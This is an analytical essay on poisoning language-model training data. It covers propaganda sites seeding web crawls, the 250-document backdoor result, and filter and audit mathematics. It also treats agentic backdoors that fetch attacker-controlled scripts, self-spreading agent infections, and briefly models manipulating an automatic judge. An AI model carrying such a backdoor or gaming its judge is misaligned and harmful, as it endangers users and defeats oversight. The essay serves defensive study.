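Some groups are already trying to influence AI systems through what they publish. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab thinks the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in bulk, is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of language models. Its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

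Archived pages do not necessarily become training data, as DFRLab concluded after testing a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it could continue it. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of them. This failure is weak evidence that Meta excluded the pages, because models often cannot reproduce text that they saw only once or twice. The RT result shows that the model memorised an article, but not that the article changed its answers on the subject. Most Pravda pages are too recent for this model, so their effect is unknown.

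Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide companies had spammed a forum for biohackers to influence AI answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit community with 46,000 followers whose posts briefly put a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Reddit told AdNews that its improved detection had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments.

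The rabies claim probably entered through live search, in which a system reads current web pages while composing an answer. Live search involves no training, and DFRLab points out that a search provider can keep such claims out by blocking their source. Neither the peptide case nor the rabies case is evidence of poisoned training data. Poison Fountain, a project that Futurism covered in January 2026, does target training data by leading AI companies' crawlers to collect poisoned text, but Futurism described the damage it could do as theoretical. None of these cases involves a known backdoor.

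### Is access the real obstacle?

Anthropic argued that publishing the 250-document finding would give attackers little help, because their main difficulty had always been getting any text they control into a training corpus, not the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

That is probably true up to a point. The 250 gibberish documents together contain about 315,000 words, roughly the length of three novels, and Dolma 3's pipeline includes filters for length and repetition. Souly and colleagues also suspected that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. One enormous page could supply too few of them unless the developer splits it up and scatters the pieces. None of the pretraining experiments compared one long document with many short ones.

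The argument also assumes that every document an attacker submits gets into the corpus. When the chance of admission, *p*, is small, the number of documents needed matters as much as access does. If *p* is 0.13%, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, while placing 155,000, or 0.1% of the 13B model's corpus, would take about 120 million.

The formula gives the average number of documents admitted, which is a reliable guide to the actual number only if documents get in independently of each other. Someone who publishes 190,000 documents on unrelated sites can expect about 250 to be admitted, give or take 16. If they are all on one site, a developer can remove them all by blocking that site. A developer's judgements about sources can therefore keep out more documents than the average suggests.

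### How the probability changes as corpora grow

Suppose that developers picked documents at random from *W* eligible ones on the web until they had *D*. The admission probability would be

$$p = \frac{D}{W}$$

so doubling the corpus without any growth in the eligible web would double *p* and halve *N*. Developers do not pick at random, but the pressure is real. Carlini and colleagues noted that a compute-optimal model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, and that dataset builders had turned to a wider and wider range of untrusted sources to reach such sizes.

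A developer can also double a corpus by licensing archives that outsiders cannot write to, in which case *p* for a web page stays the same. If the plentiful licensed text lets the developer select web pages more strictly, *p* falls.

Developers increasingly train on synthetic text made by having a model rewrite web pages. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal of the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived in substance. A developer who makes several rewrites of each page could multiply the surviving claims.

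Publishers are also changing what text is available for training. Tori Noble wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that website operators increasingly say they need to block the bots that collect text for AI. If reputable sites block these bots and attackers' pages stay open, poisoned pages will make up a larger share of the text that can be collected, and developers short of text may accept pages they would once have rejected. Graf and colleagues measured a single pipeline, so we can only guess which of these effects is larger.

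### What a filter does to the numbers

A filter that catches a fraction *r* of the poison multiplies the admission probability by 1 − *r*. To end up with *n* documents, the attacker must get

$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

of them as far as the filter. One that catches 99% raises the requirement from 250 documents to 25,000, and the number of attempts at 0.13% from 190,000 to 19 million.

The filter will also flag clean documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 13B model's corpus of 260 billion tokens holds 260 million documents. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags 260,000 clean ones, alongside about 248 poisoned ones. If *f* is the false-alarm rate and *D* now counts documents, the proportion of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

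$$\frac{rn}{rn + fD}$$

which here is about one in 1,050. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens it would be about one in 40,000, because the clean documents multiply and the poisoned ones do not. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need more than two working years for the smaller corpus and more than eighty for the larger. That rules out human review as a routine check, even if reviewers could recognise the poison.

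Deleting everything the filter flags removes only 0.1% of the text, whatever the size of the corpus, and still catches 99% of the poison. A larger corpus therefore makes it harder to discover that an attack took place, or who was behind it, but not much harder to stop the attack.

However, a filter that flags odd text will tend to remove unusual but legitimate writing, and Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

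The figure of 25,000 also assumes that each poisoned document has an independent 1% chance of escaping the filter. Documents made in the same way tend to share whatever feature the filter detects, so it may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents on average across many attacks may still miss one attack completely, and a well-informed attacker would use that one.

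### How good are current filters?

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter for captioned images caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average across 19 poisoned datasets and flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Three rival filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. The catch rate is close to the one in the example, but the false-alarm rate is not. Catching 98.4% would raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs from 250 to about 15,600. But on at least one dataset the catch rate was as low as 90%, and at that rate the attacker would need only 2,500. In the example corpus, a false-alarm rate of 5.4% would delete 14 million clean documents, which a developer with text to spare might accept. These results come from images, however, and may not carry over to web text.

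Rare poison is a particular problem for filters that compare examples with each other. Many of them look for a cluster of examples that the model represents in an unusual way. *GradSentry* (2026) points out that such methods need enough poisoned and clean data, and perform worse when the two groups are very unequal in size. A larger corpus therefore makes poison harder for these filters to detect, since the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of it. *GradSentry* instead scores each example separately. It computes the change that the example would cause in the model's output layer, measures how widely that change spreads over different directions, and removes the examples with the widest spread. This requires running a model over every example, which is practical for a fine-tuning set but takes a lot of compute for trillions of tokens.

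Other poisoned documents have no conspicuous feature. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) judges training-stage defences largely ineffective against poisoned examples that look statistically normal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document was also harder to filter. The paper concludes that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document.

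A developer can also treat text differently depending on its source, which doesn't require recognising poison. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous submissions, and comparing successive crawls to flag pages with new comments. These measures lower *p* directly, but they would also leave a model with less of the informal conversation that makes discussion pages useful.

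### Looking for the backdoor in the finished model

Searching a trained model for a backdoor takes no more work when the corpus is larger. But the developer does not know the trigger, and there are too many possible strings to test them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> triggers of just three tokens.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, tested an audit for a related problem, in which poisoned fine-tuning data make a model insert some chosen content whenever it performs a particular task. There is no trigger phrase. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, in two stages:

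1. Both models receive prompts from 141 candidate tasks, and the auditor measures how far apart their probabilities for the next token are. The three tasks with the largest difference go to the next stage.
2. Both models answer prompts from those tasks repeatedly. The auditor looks for phrases that keep recurring in the fine-tuned model's answers and never occur in the base model's, and raises an alarm if one turns up in at least 60% of answers.

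The first stage is not enough on its own, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. Sun and colleagues ran the audit on 216 poisoned models from two families, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit detected stronger attacks more often and raised few false alarms on clean models. It can therefore miss weak poisoning, which is tolerable if that poisoning does little harm.

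For poisoned pretraining data, the main difficulty is that the base model is itself poisoned, so there is no clean one to compare against. The method also needs the affected task to be on the auditor's list, and a backdoor with a secret trigger would not show up on ordinary prompts. Some other methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, but Sun and colleagues note that many detectors assume knowledge an auditor may lack, such as the possible target outputs or a set of models known to be clean.

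A developer can instead try to disable backdoors without finding them. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender adds its own poisoned data during instruction tuning to neutralise any backdoor an attacker may have planted. Unlike corrective fine-tuning, this method does not require the defender to know what behaviour the attacker chose.

### Limiting what the model can do

*Agentic Backdoors* describes checks on a deployed agent's actions as more practical than relying on clean data, which nobody can guarantee. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue a command, and the developer can intervene at that point. The developer can run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), with only the permissions its task requires and a list of approved operations. A person can confirm risky commands, and a classifier can screen actions before they run.

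These measures work equally well whether the corpus held 12 billion tokens or 10 trillion. They also work against triggers made of ordinary text, which a developer cannot strip from the input without making the agent less useful. But they depend on recognising a bad action, and a busy user might approve the malicious command in that study because it came in response to what looked like routine setup work. Checks on actions help even less when the harm lies in the text itself, such as a biased recommendation or a subtle flaw in code that the agent writes. The researchers describe planted code flaws as an especially worrying possibility, but they did not test it.

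### Does moving first put the attacker at a disadvantage?

Anthropic also defended publication by arguing that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model, so only the defender can adapt.

When the developer has already stored a corpus, the defender moves after the attacker. A filter invented in 2027 can search a crawl from 2025, and nobody can rewrite the stored pages to evade it. Action checks let the defender act even later. Delay can create the same advantage where it would not otherwise exist. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia held back each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime, the share of malicious edits caught would rise from 50% to 90%. That would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot, although edits subtle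 enough to pass for genuine would remain.

The argument fails for datasets that consist of web addresses, because the content can change after the curator has inspected it. The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and have users discard files that don't match. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers, but three newer datasets appeared after the warning without them. Harmless changes such as resizing also alter a hash. Of the 2.9 million CC-3M images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded most of the usable data.

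Attackers can also adapt from one crawl to the next. Developers of open models publish their filters and data sources, and Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who tests a document against those filters before publishing it. Each new crawl gives the attacker another chance, while the developer must choose a filter before a training run that may last months. A developer who later finds a better filter can remove the poison from the next model's data, but not from a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

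## Does an attacker with fixed resources gain leverage as models grow?

An attacker with fixed resources probably gains leverage as models grow, mainly because a backdoor in a larger model can do more harm. If 250 documents are enough in any corpus, planting a simple backdoor takes the same effort in every generation of models. It gets easier only if larger models need fewer documents or larger corpora include more of what an attacker publishes, and there is little direct evidence for either. An optimist can argue that the attacker's limited resources cap the harm, whatever the size of the model.

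### The case for a ceiling

An outside attacker with a few thousand dollars and some free time has the same resources whether the target model has 13 billion parameters or a trillion, while the developer has more to spend on defence with each generation. On this view, the harm a poisoner can do depends on the poisoner's own resources and shouldn't get much worse as models grow.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In one, adversarial Goodhart, the trouble comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. They mention a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Pretraining is open to the same kind of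 abuse. The developer wants a useful and trustworthy model but optimises how well it predicts a corpus, and a poisoner can add text that only a backdoored model predicts well.

AI safety researchers often have a different opponent in mind, the model itself, which improves with every generation while a person who posts poisoned web pages does not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers optimise a language model against an imperfect automatic judge of its answers. It uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where the model manipulates the judge. The paper describes this as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models were too weak, but warns that its findings might no longer hold once models become capable enough.

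No prominent author seems to have made the ceiling argument about data poisoning in particular. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, comes closest. It counts the problem of hostile attacks as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still trick systems into giving them 10% more in a trade, or temporarily divert most of a system's resources, provided they did no lasting damage and eventually ran out of tricks. The essay doesn't argue that systems will meet this standard, and it put the chance that they never will at 35%.

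### Who does the optimising?

An attacker with limited resources can still have a large effect on a model. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimising the measure, and in pretraining the developer, not the attacker, supplies all of that power.

One of their models shows how this helps an adversary. A regulator wants states of the world with a high value of *G*<sub>R</sub> but can observe only *M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*, where *X* is irrelevant, and keeps the states that score highest. An agent who knows this, and who wants a high *G*<sub>A</sub>, selects states beforehand by the product *M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub>*X*. To put numbers on it, suppose that *G*<sub>R</sub>, *G*<sub>A</sub> and *X* are independent and follow the same bell curve, and that the agent only removes the states where *G*<sub>A</sub> and *X* have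 opposite signs. If the regulator then keeps a share *s* of the remaining states, the average of *G*<sub>A</sub> among them, in standard deviations, is

$$0.8\,(1-s)$$

The agent gains nothing if the regulator keeps everything, 0.4 if the regulator keeps the top half, and 0.79 if the regulator keeps the top 1%, although the agent does the same amount of work each time. By the formula, the average never exceeds 0.8 unless the agent selects harder. This limits how closely the result follows the agent's wishes, but it doesn't determine how much is at stake when it does.

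The FAR.AI essay describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Researchers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo. The opponent attacked through its moves rather than through training data, so the case is only an analogy. Still, it suggests that an attacker with far fewer resources can do more than a little damage.

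### What would count as leverage

People who say that poisoners gain leverage may be talking about the cost of one backdoor, about the saving compared with what the percentage view predicted, or about the harm that each unit of cost buys. If an attacker needs *n* documents in the corpus, publishing one costs *c*, and each gets in with probability *p*, then the cost *K* of a backdoor that does harm *H*, and the leverage *L* in the last sense, are

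$$K = \frac{c\,n}{p}, \qquad L = \frac{H}{K} = \frac{H\,p}{c\,n}$$

The table compares rules for how *n* grows as the corpus grows from the largest in the pretraining experiments to 15 trillion tokens. All rows assume documents of 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' study.

| Rule | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 0.1% | about 155,000 | about 8.9 million | 58-fold |
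| Fixed share, starting from 250 documents | 250 | about 14,400 | 58-fold |
| Exponential fading, at the fastest rate the experiments allow | 250 | about 13,100 | 52-fold |
| Power law with γ = 0.30, the ceiling from the experiments | 250 | about 840 | 3.4-fold |
| Fixed count | 250 | 250 | none |

The reduction in poisoned documents relative to the 0.1% rule is the most striking of the three quantities but the least informative. At 260 billion training tokens, 250 documents are about 620 times fewer than the rule requires, and at 15 trillion they are about 35,700 times fewer. The reduction grows 58-fold because the old forecast rises with the amount of training data, not because the attack gets easier.

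The last column is more useful because, if *c* and *p* stay the same, it is also the factor by which harm per backdoor would have to grow to keep the attacker's leverage level. Any increase in harm raises leverage if the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, but harm would have to rise 58-fold to keep leverage level if the attack needs a fixed share of the training data.

The cost *c* may be falling, which weakens the premise that the attacker's resources are fixed. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats from generative AI, puts the price of small commercial models at under $1 per million tokens. Text that a model writes usually costs more than text it reads, so a generous estimate is $10 per million. At that price, a model could write 250 documents for about $4 and 13,100 for about $220. Even the 8.9 million documents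 of the 0.1% rule would cost about $150,000 to write. If prices fall, a fixed dollar budget buys more text, but getting that text into a corpus remains expensive.

### Do attacks get easier, or just no harder?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They reason that opportunities to insert malicious content grow in proportion to the training data, while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. Their experiments support the claim about the number of documents. They could not test whether the opportunities grow, because they put the poison into the corpus themselves.

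Suppose that the number of documents needed grows with the corpus as *D*<sup>γ</sup>, as before, and that the admission probability grows as *D*<sup>α</sup>. The cost of a backdoor then changes as

$$K \propto D^{\gamma-\alpha}$$

Attacks get easier only if α is greater than γ. Souly and colleagues suppose that opportunities grow in proportion to the data, which makes α equal to 1. That would be right if developers drew ever larger random samples from a web of fixed size. But then attacks would not have become harder even if they required a fixed percentage of the data, because someone who wrote 0.1% of the web would have written about 0.1% of any random sample from it. The old reassurance therefore also depended on larger corpora admitting no more of the attacker's pages.

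Real developers filter their data, so α is probably well below 1. In the study that inserted comments into archived web pages, about 4% of comments survived on pages that had a comment section, and 72% would have survived if the developer had switched off every filter. The admission probability *p* on such pages can therefore rise at most 18-fold, well below the 58-fold growth in the table. It could also fall if developers become more selective. With γ at its ceiling of 0.30, *p* would have to rise 3.4-fold over this range to keep the attacker's cost constant.

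Larger models might also need fewer poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues combine their results with those of Bowen and colleagues, who found larger models easier to poison in fine-tuning, and infer that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly susceptible. In their own pretraining runs, the 600M model learned the backdoor late, but models did not become easier to poison from 2 to 13 billion parameters. It is fair to conclude from those runs that larger models are no harder to poison, but the claim that they will be easier to poison is a prediction about crawling and filtering.

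Anthropic points out that access limits attackers more than the number of documents does, which also weakens the prediction. If access is the bottleneck, the attacker's leverage depends on how α behaves, and nobody has measured the same kind of poison in both a small and a large corpus.

### If corpora stop growing

Training corpora with published sizes have grown a lot since 2022, when Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a language model of that name, reports a pretraining corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, collected up to March 2026. Other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, which is why the table above uses that figure. Many commercial developers do not publish the size of their corpora, so it is hard to say how typical Motif 3's is.

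Training corpora may stop growing, either because good text runs out or because developers find better uses for their computing power than longer pretraining. The percentage view would then no longer imply that each new model is safer than the last. Like the count view, it would imply that the attacker's task stays the same. The attacker would lose only the chance that a growing corpus lets in more poison. Harm per backdoor could still rise, so the argument for rising leverage depends much less on corpus growth than it first appears to.

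An attacker's leverage may depend more on how training corpora grow than on whether they grow. A poisoned document that gets into a shared collection reaches every model whose developer uses that collection. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus, for example, came from the publicly released parts of NVIDIA's Nemotron pretraining data. If ten developers train on the same 250 poisoned documents, the attacker's cost per backdoored model falls to a tenth, even though *n* and *p* have not changed.

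Sharing training data also helps defenders. Once a publisher releases a collection, its contents stay fixed, so an attacker can no longer add to it and anyone can search it for poison. A developer who finds some can warn the others. But this works only if somebody looks for the right thing, and a developer who reuses a collection may assume that someone else already has.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

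The table's last four rows differ so much because the pretraining experiments stop at 260 billion tokens, and a corpus like Motif 3's is 58 times larger. Work on larger models only partly fills the gap. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters but did not vary the amount of clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The researchers say the most consequential open question is whether the survival of backdoors through post-training follows any known scaling law.

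The most serious challenge to a constant count is forgetting, although the evidence favours slower fading than the worst case in the table. Even that worst case, about 13,100 documents, would stop a casual attacker but be routine for an organised campaign. The Pravda network's English-language site alone had about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl by November 2025.

Nor is a constant count a law of learning that developers must accept. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the most data-efficient learner needs *n*<sub>c</sub> clean examples to get a prediction right, then out of *N* training examples a defence can tolerate at most a number of poisoned ones proportional to

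$$\frac{N}{n_c}$$

The intuition is that if more than one in every *n*<sub>c</sub> examples in a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of *n*<sub>c</sub> examples can be expected to include a poisoned one. Because *n*<sub>c</sub> is fixed for a given task, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass this limit grows in proportion to the dataset. In principle, then, a larger corpus could make a model harder to poison.

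A developer could make the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grow with the corpus by splitting it into blocks of 12 billion tokens, training a 600M-parameter model on each block, and taking a majority vote of the models on every answer. A poisoned document can affect only the model trained on its block, so the attacker has to corrupt more than half of the models. A corpus of 260 billion tokens makes 21 blocks, and in the worst case 11 documents could be enough. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens makes 1,250 blocks, and the attacker needs at least 626 documents. In practice the attacker would need far more, because 100 gibberish documents failed to backdoor even one model of that size.

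The drawback is that every answer comes from models with 600 million parameters, which would be too weak to sell. A developer who used larger blocks to get better models would have fewer votes. The conjecture also has a narrower scope than its formula suggests. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture's reasoning treats each test input as having its own poisoned examples, whereas in an attack on general performance the same poison affects all inputs at once. The conjecture is most useful here as a reminder that the count of 250 describes ordinary training, in which one model is trained on all the data.

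### Which harms are worth the price

A backdoor that makes a chatbot produce gibberish is worth little to most attackers, so the argument for growing leverage holds only if more valuable backdoors also take few poisoned documents. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a few poisoned documents are also enough to backdoor agents, but in a setting where the attacker can poison the training data directly, which an outsider on the web cannot do. In the pretraining study of agents, about 500,000 poisoned documents gave a strong backdoor, and 2,500 gave a barely detectable one.

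A harmful backdoor takes more poisoned documents than a gibberish one, but that does not by itself undo the argument. If 500,000 documents were enough in a corpus of any size, an attacker would need no more of them for a larger model than for a smaller one. Whether the number would stay at 500,000 is unknown, because the researchers tried it only in a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

A behaviour that is simple to learn, and so may need few examples, can still be valuable to an attacker. In the agentic backdoor, the model only had to learn one fixed command, which fetched a script from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time after the model was in use, and so could decide later what the command would do. Another model checked the commands produced in response to the ordinary-text trigger and judged 98.5% of them capable of running as written.

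Some harms require more than a fixed command. The same researchers did not show that pretraining poison can plant commands that adapt to the state of a computer, or triggers that depend on a combination of conditions. A hidden flaw tailored to each program an agent edits would be valuable to an attacker, but nobody knows what resources it would take. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) combines evidence from many such experiments but does not assume that a success rate from one applies to another, and the same caution is sensible for the 250-document result.

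Some attacks lose leverage as models and their training data grow, including those meant to make a model generally worse, because damage to general quality depends on the poison's share of the data. In the solvable model of Halder and colleagues, damage scales as a power of that share. If the chance of a value above *u* falls as 1/*u*<sup>*q*</sup>, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when each quantity has few clean examples and 2 − 2/*q* when it has many. With *q* = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5. If the corpus grew 58-fold and the amount of poison stayed the same, the attacker would do between a fifteenth and about a 440th of the damage, unless larger models are also more sensitive.

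### Harm per backdoor

The resources needed to backdoor a model do not depend on how many people use it. A working backdoor is present in every running copy, so backdooring one model that a thousand companies use gives the attacker a thousand possible targets. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure, meaning that the usual assumption of independent failures no longer holds when everyone runs the same model.

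The harm from one activation also depends on what the model is allowed to do. The 2026 review by Zhang and colleagues describes a shift from harmful output to harmful action, as agents read files, retrieve credentials, run code and make payments, sometimes before anyone has checked. A backdoored chatbot can mislead its user, but a backdoored agent with access to a company's servers can also delete the company's data. Giving a model these permissions doesn't require a larger training corpus, although people are most likely to trust larger and more capable models with such work.

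Suppose a model trained on 15 trillion tokens is deployed in ten times as many places as one trained on 260 billion, and nothing else differs. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed, the attacker's leverage rises tenfold. If γ is 0.30, it rises about threefold. If backdoors fade at the fastest rate consistent with the experiments, it falls to about a fifth. The growth in harm matters as much as the growth in *n*, but is much harder to measure.

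Self-spreading attacks could make harm depend even less on the attacker's resources. Matsuoka works through an invented example with two kinds of agents that pass malicious instructions to each other in messages or shared memory. An infected agent infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average, so the attack would die out if it spread only within each kind. Because the two kinds also infect each other, each generation of infections is eventually 1.092 times as large as the last, and the attack can sustain itself. Isolating agents from outside messages and limiting what they store lowers this factor to 0.381. The attack needs no poisoned training data, but a backdoored model could respond to a message carrying these instructions as the attacker intended.

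Permissions also limit the harm an attacker can do. A backdoored agent cannot delete data it lacks permission to delete, and a model on a computer with no network connection cannot send secrets to anyone. The companies that deploy the model set this limit, and it holds regardless of the attacker's resources. It weakens as companies give agents more access so that they can do more work.

Wide use of a model also makes a backdoor riskier for the attacker, because more users mean more chances for someone to notice strange behaviour, and a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it for everyone at once. An attacker can reduce that risk by using the backdoor rarely, but this also reduces the harm. Attackers may also have easier methods, such as placing malicious instructions in a page that an agent reads, which requires no influence over its training. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5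 August 2026 and found no public case in which a hidden behaviour of this kind had led to destruction across many systems at once.
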